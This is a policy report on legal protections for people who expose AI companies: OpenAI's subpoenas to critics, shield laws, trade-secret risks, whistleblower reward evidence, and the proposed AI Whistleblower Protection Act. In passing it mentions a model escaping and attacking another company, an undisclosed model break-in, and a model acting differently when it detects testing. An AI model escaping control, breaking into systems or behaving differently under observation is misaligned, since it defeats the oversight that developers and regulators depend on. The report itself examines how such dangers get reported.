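A company that is fighting a lawsuit against someone else can subpoena a critic's papers if they might be relevant, without suing the critic. An anti-SLAPP motion normally doesn't help the critic, because there is no claim against them to dismiss. The critic has other good objections, but may have to pay a lawyer to make them. Reporters who receive leaked documents are in a stronger position, because they can often refuse to name a source, and the First Amendment often lets them publish true information that the source had no right to share. Neither rule stops the company from finding and punishing the source.

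### How a subpoena reaches an outsider

In a federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can send a subpoena to a *non-party* (someone outside the case) without asking a judge first. The material they demand must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas set out that test in its *Order* (2026), when two of Elon Musk's companies sought documents from OpenAI.

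A non-party who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing, usually within 14 days. The side that wants the documents then gets them only if a judge orders the non-party to comply. The non-party can also ask the judge to cancel, or *quash*, the subpoena. If the non-party ignores it, a judge can hold them in contempt.

Well-funded non-parties routinely make these objections. In *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic resisted testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, his former employer. He argued that he knew nothing unique, that the claimants had not first tried to get the information from OpenAI, and that testifying would be an undue burden. In September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI and Anthropic to supply evidence for lawsuits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers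 suing Meta* (2026).

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 and tried to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign", and on August 12, 2025 a federal judge let that claim go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim*, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to look for people who were helping Musk. It was also interested in Meta, because Musk had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to help finance a $97 billion bid for OpenAI (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025).

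OpenAI also sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. By October, at least seven had said they received one, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included Encode, a three-person group that worked on California's SB 53, and The Midas Project, whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. Johnston and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, also received personal subpoenas. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinnertime while lawmakers were still debating SB 53.

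thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the nine requests in Calvin's subpoena. Several asked about Musk's donations to Encode or his involvement in its work. Others demanded:

- the name of every Encode funder, with the date and amount of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to them;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI.

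The subpoenas sent to the Midas Project made similar demands about funding and governance but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors (Fortune (2025)). He described a demand for "all" documents as standard language that lawyers later negotiate down. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the company wanted to learn who funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder.

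Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Johnston said he would have gladly answered a question about Musk's money, and that his group had raised less than $75,000 the year before. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, noted that Encode's brief already disclosed its funding and that The Midas Project had not filed a brief. Page had campaigned alongside several of the groups, but he accepted that OpenAI was entitled to make well-founded, narrow requests about Musk's alleged harassment.

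The questions about Musk's donations seem reasonable, but the demand for every message about SB 53 seems too broad, because it included messages that had nothing to do with Musk. Those messages could also have shown OpenAI which of its own employees had talked to the bill's supporters.

In August a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery" the company was attempting. Meta had separately objected that OpenAI should get the papers from Musk and his AI company (Malay Mail, 2025). By the end of the month a magistrate judge had ruled that evidence about the bid and Meta's role would have to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

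No judge appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' own objections. Calvin said that he submitted a written objection and that OpenAI never replied. In October Kwon said that discovery had closed, with most of the company's questions unanswered. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk lost at trial in May 2026 because he had sued too late, though Local News Matters noted that other claims and counterclaims were still unresolved.

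### The right to private association

Besides objecting on grounds of relevance and burden, a campaign group can also claim a constitutional *associational privilege*. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of a civil rights group whose members faced violence and dismissal if their names became public. The privilege can also limit demands from private litigants, because those demands need a court's power to be enforced.

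In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted internal messages from the campaign that had promoted it. The Ninth Circuit held that a group that objects to such a request must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored.

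OpenAI would have struggled to meet that test to get a list of every donor. But *Perry* protected private, internal messages about campaign strategy, so it applies less clearly to a nonprofit's emails to a lawmaker or to a former OpenAI employee.

In a recent West Virginia case, a court applied freedom of association to a state official's subpoenas. The attorney general had demanded ten years of files from two environmental groups, including unpublished drafts and internal arguments. On October 29, 2026, a federal judge blocked the subpoenas for 14 days, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). The judge stressed that the groups sold nothing relevant and that the attorney general had not identified any consumer who was cheated. OpenAI had a stronger position than the attorney general in one respect, because some evidence about Musk could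 support a claim it was still pursuing.

Fighting a subpoena costs money even when the objection succeeds. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching the records would be expensive and that a motion to quash would cost just as much. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute as the reason.

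A judge can make a company pay if it took no reasonable steps to spare a non-party undue expense, but the non-party usually has to ask, which means more legal work. A better rule would make large companies pay a small non-party's reasonable costs from the start, giving the companies a reason to subpoena only what they need.

### When the engineer goes to a reporter

The Midas Project's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. A newspaper in the same position could, in about 40 states, rely on a *shield law*, which lets journalists refuse to identify their sources. In California, a judge cannot hold a journalist in contempt for withholding a source's name or unpublished material. The protection is weaker if the company has sued the journalist, because the judge can penalize a refusal in other ways. A criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can also sometimes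 outweigh the protection.

Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The House passed one, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that reporters have no First Amendment right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. Most federal appeals courts still give them some protection in civil cases, usually by requiring the other side to show that it needs the information and cannot get it elsewhere. A developer can therefore avoid a strong state shield law by suing under federal trade-secret law, which leaves the reporter with this less certain federal protection.

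Campaigners may also qualify for the federal reporter's privilege if they gather information in order to publish it. The Ninth Circuit extended the privilege to the author of an investigative book in *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), and Johnston could have claimed it for the report he published on OpenAI. Encode's lobbying emails would be much harder to describe as journalism.

Sources also have some protection against reporters who break their promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name.

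### How companies identify a source

Shield laws limit what a court can demand from a reporter, but an AI developer can search its own records without going to court. If an article reports a leaked test result, those records may show who opened, copied or printed it beforehand. If only a few people did, the developer may not need the reporter's help. It can also give each recipient a slightly different version of a document and compare those versions with the published one. An engineer who describes the result in their own words leaves less evidence than one who hands over the file.

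Phone companies and email providers also hold evidence. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars email providers from giving private litigants the contents of messages, but it lets providers disclose other records, such as who contacted whom and when, which may be enough to identify a source.

Prosecutors can get more, including the contents of emails if they have a warrant. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had mostly stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations.

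### Publishing what someone else leaked

The leading case on leaked information is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, and a radio host, Frederick Vopper, later played the tape on air. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the officials could not recover damages from him. Vopper had no part in the illegal recording, the tape was genuine, and its subject was a matter of public concern.

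A reporter who passively receives a test result that reveals a danger fits this description well, but one who helps the engineer get around a password does not and could be liable for the intrusion. *Bartnicki* also left open whether the same rule covers trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the call deserved less privacy because it included a threat of violence. That reasoning should help a reporter who reveals a public danger, but not one who reveals how a developer trains its models.

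Trade-secret statutes can apply to anyone who discloses a secret knowing that their source had a duty to keep it. Companies sometimes fail to prove that knowledge. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI staff (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A reporter who quotes a document marked confidential would find it hard to deny knowing about the source's duty, so their main defence would be the First Amendment.

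Courts are especially reluctant to stop publication in advance. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to bar a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, even though Ford was likely to show that the publisher had broken trade-secret law. The refusal did not rule out damages later.

California's best-known decision on leaked product plans is *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). After two websites published details of an unreleased Apple audio device, Apple sued the unknown leakers and tried to get their names through the sites and an email provider. The appeals court blocked both attempts. It held that the state's shield law covered the sites as well as traditional newspapers, that Apple had not done enough to find the leakers by other means, and that the Stored Communications Act protected the emails.

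*O'Grady* would help a newsletter that reports on an AI developer, but the court did not decide whether the sites could owe damages for publishing a secret. Apple sued another site, Think Secret, for publishing secrets. They settled in 2007, and the site closed without naming its sources.

### Protection for sources and reporters in Europe

European courts have protected sources against companies for decades. William Goodwin, a trainee reporter at a British magazine, received confidential financial information about a software company in 1989. British courts stopped him from publishing it and fined him £5,000 for refusing to name his source. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the order to name the source violated his freedom of expression. Britain remains bound by the court's decisions.

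Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has generally barred authorities in the EU from forcing journalists to reveal their sources, and from searching journalists or putting spyware on their devices to identify those sources. Any exception needs a legal basis, an overriding public interest and, normally, prior approval from a judge or another independent body. The protection also covers people close to a journalist who might know the source. It applies to professional media, so a campaign group that occasionally publishes reports might not qualify.

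The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 addresses the question that *Bartnicki* left open. Courts must reject a trade-secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression, including media freedom. They must also reject it if the defendant revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A reporter in Paris could rely on the first exception even if the developer had broken no rule, though a French court would still weigh the company's interest in secrecy. An engineer working for the developer in Paris might rely on the second, as well as on the EU rules on going public.

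### What the engineer risks and what the reporter risks

Suppose the engineer and the reporter in the test case are both in California, and the reporter played no part in obtaining the material. Their legal risks depend heavily on what the engineer hands over.

| Material | Reporter who publishes it | Engineer who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the danger | Little risk if it is accurate | Dismissal and a contract claim |
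| Full test log | Probably safe, but a trade-secret claim is possible | Dismissal, contract and trade-secret claims |
| Training methods | Serious risk of a trade-secret claim | The same claims, with a weaker public-interest argument |
| Model weights | High risk, possibly including prosecution | The same claims, and probably prosecution |

The engineer has less legal protection in version B, where the company has broken no clear rule, than in version A, where the published safety report conceals the result. The reporter's protection is nearly the same in both, because the danger is a matter of public concern either way.

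In *Bartnicki*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish the person responsible, not someone who later publishes the information. This is why the reporter is so much safer than the engineer. The approach makes sense for someone who secretly records a private call, but it works less well when a leak is the only way the public could learn of a danger, because the engineer bears nearly all the punishment for a disclosure that benefits everyone else.

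A safety disclosure should contain only what a reader needs to judge the danger. That excludes model weights, because nobody needs them to understand a warning, and anyone who gets them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Criminal law also takes account of the leaker's purpose. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes people who steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A separate offence covers people who steal them for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, intending or knowing that the theft will harm the owner. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. If an engineer instead gave a newspaper a test result, took no money and left out the technical details,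 a prosecutor would struggle to prove the economic motive that the second offence requires.

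## Whether protection produces reports, and whether authorities can use them

The laws covered so far can make disclosure safer, but they do little good if people still stay silent or nobody acts on their reports. Evidence from other industries suggests that cash rewards lead more people to report fraud, but there is much less evidence that bans on retaliation do. US authorities have the power to act on a report that an AI company lied about a danger, but they have few powers over a danger that breaks no law.

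### The origin of the 40% figure

Ganz and Koch repeat a claim from Katyal's 2018 article that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Katyal took the claim from a newspaper column. The numbers match the *2016 Report to the Nations*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Its members described 2,410 cases they had investigated between January 2014 and October 2015, according to Hofmann in *ACFE Report to the Nations*. A tip was the first sign of fraud in 39.1% of the cases, and an internal audit in 16.5%.

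However, only 51.5% of the tips came from employees. Most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employees therefore exposed about 20% of the frauds, or about 26% if they also sent all the anonymous tips. The 2026 edition gives a similar figure of about 24%. Tips exposed 43% of frauds, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and employees supplied 55% of the tips, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

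The 2016 figures are also a poor guide to AI because 83.5% of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing an organization's assets. An employee who reports a colleague for theft is usually helping the employer, whereas the engineer in the test case would be accusing the employer. Only 7.4% of tips went first to the police or a regulator, although the share rose to 20.4% when the suspect was a senior manager.

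The survey offers some support for internal channels like the one SB 53 requires. Tips exposed 47.3% of frauds at organizations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without. Size probably explains part of that gap, since larger organizations are more likely to have hotlines and other controls.

### Who reveals fraud by large companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied a closer parallel. They began with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. Removing dismissed cases and small settlements left 216 alleged frauds. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

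Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds they studied, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and regulators outside finance each accounted for 13%. The study credited whoever started the chain of events, so it attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. This method may undercount employees, because an employee who was a reporter's secret source would be counted as the media.

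Employees revealed 41% of the fraud in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when it is defrauded and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such fraud is common in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million.

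By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed how often employees revealed fraud. Their sample ended only two years after the act passed, when few employees could have known how well the protections would work.

Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied claims from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that employees won only 3.6% of them at the initial stage, an investigation by OSHA. A low success rate doesn't prove that a law is failing, since weak claims lose and companies often settle strong ones. British tribunal figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because many whistleblowing claims are settled or withdrawn before any ruling. Still, the early American figures would have given an engineer little reason to feel safe.

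### What cash rewards change

The difference between healthcare and other industries could have causes besides money. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect of rewards more directly, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three federal appeals court decisions, issued at different times, made such lawsuits more lucrative for whistleblowers in some parts of the country. Dey and colleagues compared those places with others over the same period.

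Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the potential rewards had risen. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would probably have rejected more of them quickly. Dey and colleagues also did not find that people became less likely to tell their employer first, which critics of rewards had feared.

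Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers. According to the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, employers retaliated in 79% of cases. The whistleblowers' incomes were later about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000. The income figures are imprecise because they are based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move house would show no loss.

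An AI engineer has more to lose. A typical Anthropic engineer reportedly earns $557,000, and losing the same percentage of that would mean losing about $48,000 a year, plus any unvested shares. A $140,000 reward would cover less than three years of the lost pay.

Research by the accounting scholar Heemin Lee, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, suggests that state laws offering rewards can also deter some fraud.

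Money may matter less to people who already feel a moral duty to report. In an experiment published in 2010, the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that offering rewards to such people could be unnecessary or counterproductive. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied had a moral motive, and that financial incentives played a part in 27% of cases. But rewards were rarely available to those whistleblowers, and Beri and Baker still recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

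A reward programme also needs a way to discourage bad tips. People who sue under the False Claims Act risk their own time and money if they lose. In a theoretical model, the law professors Casey and Niblett show that this cost can screen out poor information, so lower rewards and higher costs sometimes improve enforcement. Sending a tip to the SEC costs almost nothing, and the agency received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

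### How an SEC reward works

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, puts the SEC's awards for fiscal 2025 at $60 million. An AI engineer would have to get through four steps to receive one:

1. The engineer voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a possible violation of securities law.
2. The SEC brings a successful case that relies on the information.
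3. The penalties come to more than $1 million.
4. The SEC pays the engineer between 10 and 30% of the money it collects.

In version A, where the published safety report conceals the dangerous result, the company may have misled its investors. If it paid a $50 million penalty, the engineer would receive $5 million to $15 million. That could make up for a lost career at a frontier developer, although the engineer might wait years for the money.

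In version B, where the company has broken no clear rule, the engineer fails at the first step, however great the danger.

Even a reward for reporting violations of SB 53 would be small under this formula. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the engineer would get at most $300,000, less than a year's typical pay.

A government could instead pay a fixed sum from public funds to anyone who revealed a serious danger. Someone would have to decide how serious the danger was, perhaps after the company had fixed it. Investigators can usually count the missing money in a fraud case, but competent researchers may disagree about whether a model would ever have hurt anyone. A payment that rose with the estimated danger would also encourage people to exaggerate. Rewards therefore work better for exposing lies about AI risk than for exposing the risk itself.

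### Why AI staff stay silent

There is little good survey evidence about staff at frontier developers. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

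Those fears are plausible, but the 82% is easy to misread. The question covered accuracy and capability as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" also includes far more people than the few thousand who might see a frontier model's test results.

A more relevant survey is under way. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what might stop them from speaking up and which reporting channels they know about. AIWI does not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

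The survey's anonymity will make the results harder to interpret. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI plans to spot impostors through its recruitment methods, questions only insiders could answer, and checks for inconsistent replies. People who already worry about safety, or have had a bad experience, may also be more likely to take part. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could put off the most cautious staff.

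Past cases show that fear of retaliation is only one reason people stay silent. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases, and fear of retaliation had held back more than 40% of the whistleblowers. Many had also doubted that anyone would act on their report.

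The sample is small and includes only people who eventually spoke out, most of them famous. It cannot show how many others stayed silent, or whether better laws would have changed their minds. But it is closer to the AI engineer's situation than the fraud studies are, because a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations.

Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organization, and more than 80% had done so by their last report. AIWI collected the stories of six named and 16 anonymous whistleblowers from AI and large technology companies, and found that most went outside only after an internal report had failed. A company that wants to keep its problems private therefore has good reason to answer the first report properly.

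### What an authority can do with a report

How well the law protects people from retaliation does not determine whether their disclosures change anything. The staff whose documents revealed OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 had little legal protection, yet the company soon dropped the terms. A safety engineer who reports a catastrophic danger to California's Attorney General has much better protection, but the report may not change anything.

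A report is useful only if it reaches an official who can understand it and has the power to check it against the company's records and require the company to act. The table shows what the main American authorities could do in each version of the test case.

| Authority | Version A: the published safety report conceals the result | Version B: the company has broken no clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Investigate, subpoena records and sue for penalties | Refer the report to another agency, but with no clear mandate to intervene |
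| California Office of Emergency Services | Compare the report with what the company has filed | Study the risk, but with no clear power to make the company change |
| SEC | Investigate and seek penalties if the company misled investors | Very little, unless silence made a statement to investors misleading |
| Federal Trade Commission | Pursue a deceptive claim about safety | Possibly argue that selling the product is an unfair practice |
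| Justice Department | Prosecute if the concealment was fraud | Very little before a crime occurs |

**California.** The Attorney General's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI show that the office will use its powers after a public incident. It is less clear how the office would respond to a private warning. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General refers whistleblower hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, but in version B it is unclear which authority that would be. The Office of Emergency Services may be able to tell whether the engineer's account contradicts the company's filings, but in version B the engineer would have to rely on the Attorney General to pass the account on.

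Both offices also need people who can interpret a test log. Singer and colleagues studied how California should implement SB 53 and concluded that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and decide how to sort information about incidents. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI. The state is competing for a small group of experts against companies that can pay far more.

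The Institute for Law & AI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, but existing agencies can act when a risk overlaps with their usual work. For example, Merken and Scarcella note that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. An engineer at a listed developer who knew of an undisclosed break-in by one of its models could therefore give the SEC something specific to investigate.

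The SEC has at least begun to prepare for such reports. It created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies in February 2025 and has told its examiners to check what financial firms claim about AI. But under its current chairman it had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026, according to Debevoise. Its lawyers know how to prove that a company misled investors, but judging whether a safety test was sound takes different expertise.

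The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more relevant expertise, because it tests advanced models. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and is not a regulator. A covered employee could probably report to it under SB 53. The centre might confirm that the danger was real, but it would need the company's cooperation or another agency's powers to address it.

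AIWI says an insider's reports to American regulators about self-driving technology led to federal investigations and contributed to the recall of about 2 million vehicles. The case shows what a report can achieve when the recipient already has both legal authority over defects and engineers who understand the product, as these regulators did for cars. No American agency has both for frontier models.

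An engineer can make up for some of an agency's lack of expertise. A useful report would explain in plain language what the model did, who could be hurt, and which public statement or legal duty the result contradicts. It would also list the records an investigator should request, with their dates. The agency could then demand the full test log from the company, so the engineer would not have to copy it.

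The agency should then tell the engineer what it has done. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen, and they recommend deadlines like those in the EU Directive. SB 53 requires large developers, but not the Attorney General, to send monthly updates.

There is still no public sign that insiders' reports have uncovered AI incidents in California. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and outside investigators found at least one later incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks, according to Koch. Staff may have warned the authorities in confidence, but if they did, the public did not learn of these incidents any sooner.

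### What companies promise their own staff

A company can fix a problem faster than any agency if staff trust it enough to report the problem. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and pay smaller settlements. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding trouble. But it suggests that a large number of reports is not a sign of a bad company.

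Outsiders know little about how these systems work at AI companies. In July 2025, AIWI and its allies began asking developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and data on the results. Five of the six companies approached had not published a policy, according to the campaign's launch post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. By that November, OpenAI was still ahead of most rivals in publishing its policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects companies' own answers, OpenAI pointed to its public "Raising Concerns Policy", Anthropic and xAI said their policies were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

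Publishing a whistleblowing policy is not enough. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported criticism that OpenAI's policy was too general and sent reports through the company's legal team, which might later have to defend OpenAI against the person who made the report. Transformer also reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had already said that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, and the company promised a route to the board for complaints about that executive. This channel was narrower than a general whistleblowing system, but it covered breaches whether or not they were illegal. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's public code of conduct, which forbids retaliation but covers general workplace misconduct, not dangerous models.

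None of these documents shows what happens to people who use them. Nor do AIWI's public ratings, which cover only how open each company is about its policy and results, not the quality of its system. OpenAI had a published policy when it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026, but outsiders still could not tell whether it had treated them fairly. More useful evidence would include how many reports a company received, how long it took to answer them, how often it changed something, and how many of the people who reported were still employed a year later. A company could publish those figures without revealing secrets about its models.

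### Lawyers, grants and independent experts

An engineer who is unsure whether to report can get legal help first. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who take AI cases, some of them for free, and offers grants towards legal defence. A grant can pay for advice before the engineer makes a mistake, or help them continue a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to replace hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost shares.

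An engineer who sees a strange test result may need technical as well as legal advice to decide whether it is dangerous. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a secure service through which staff can anonymously question independent experts. The engineer and AIWI choose the experts together, and the engineer is supposed to ask without revealing confidential information. For example, the engineer could ask whether it would be alarming if a model behaved differently when it appeared to detect that it was being tested.

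The expert's answer could prevent a false alarm or give the engineer grounds for a reasonable belief, which most whistleblower laws require. But the expert can judge only what the engineer describes, and may not be able to give a firm answer if the question leaves out enough detail to protect the company's secrets. Sending the expert the log would be risky, because the federal trade-secret immunity would not cover it. An engineer who needs an opinion on the actual evidence should ask a lawyer how to get one before showing the evidence to anyone else.

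## Federal bills and the choice among reforms

An engineer who reports a serious but lawful danger has a retaliation claim in New York and Illinois, but in California they usually need a job the law covers and evidence of an impending catastrophe. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give that engineer a federal claim in every state. It had not become law by early December 2026. Its wording has one serious flaw, which is that the engineer might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded badly to it. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect only reports of lawbreaking and would override several state AI laws.

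### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the official U.S. Senate record. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House. More than 20 public interest groups backed the legislation that June, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, and Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry. A year later, Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, still showed no votes on the Senate bill.

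Under the U.S. Senate bill, current and former employees and independent contractors could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law related to AI, or committed while someone was developing, deploying or using it;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public health, public safety or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

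The employer can be any business that pays the worker, so a nurse could report a hospital's dangerous diagnostic system. The third category would help an engineer who finds that outsiders can download a model's weights. It fits an escape like the one in July 2026 less well, because that lapse let a model attack another company rather than letting a person take the model. An engineer would have to report such an escape as a danger.

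The permitted recipients are a supervisor, a colleague who seems to have the authority to deal with the problem, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Journalists and private evaluators are not on the list. An engineer who reported only to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might not be protected, because the center is not a regulator.

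A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The bill uses the contributing-factor test. A successful worker would get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees, but the bill offers no reward for reporting. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

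Workers have to complain to the Labor Department before they can sue, and for those complaints the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation safety law that has a 90-day deadline. The deadline to sue is much longer. Workers have up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining could lose the claim even though the deadline to sue was years away.

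In version A of the test case, where the published safety report conceals the dangerous result, the engineer would probably have two grounds for protection. The first is that the report might break federal law on deceptive business practices or securities fraud. The second is that a company that hides a danger has not responded to it appropriately. This second ground would matter if the company had broken only a state law, such as SB 53, because the federal bill does not cover violations of state law.

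In version B, where the company has broken no clear rule, the engineer would have to base a claim to protection on the danger. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, which is far short of SB 53's threshold of more than $1 billion, but the federal bill sets no minimum amount of damage.

Federal employees have had protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so courts already have experience with the phrase. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The danger from a model that can attack hospital networks and is due for release next week would rate highly on all three.

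The bill offers weaker protection for handing over documents. It protects only "lawful" acts and does not change trade-secret law, which grants immunity for confidential reports to officials only if they concern suspected violations of law. In version B, the company could argue that handing over the test log was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

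### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say no comparable statute makes a whistleblower show both a danger and a poor response to it. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might take years to settle the meaning. Until then, a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

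The bill eases this double burden by protecting reports of conduct that the worker reasonably believes is a violation, so the engineer would not have to prove that the company's response was in fact inadequate. If managers saw the result and scheduled the release anyway, the engineer's belief would be easy to defend.

Timing is a bigger problem. Read literally, the bill might not protect an engineer who tells a manager about a dangerous result on the day of the test, because the company has not yet had a chance to address the danger. That first report is the one a responsible company most wants to receive. An engineer who waited to see what managers did would be safer legally, but the delay could matter if a release was close.

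A danger that a company has actually fixed is no longer substantial, so the rest of the definition already excludes it. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare officials from reports about such dangers, but they don't need the extra words to do so. Deleting the words would burden employers very little. If Congress keeps them, it could apply them only to reports made outside the company.

### The defence bill and other proposals

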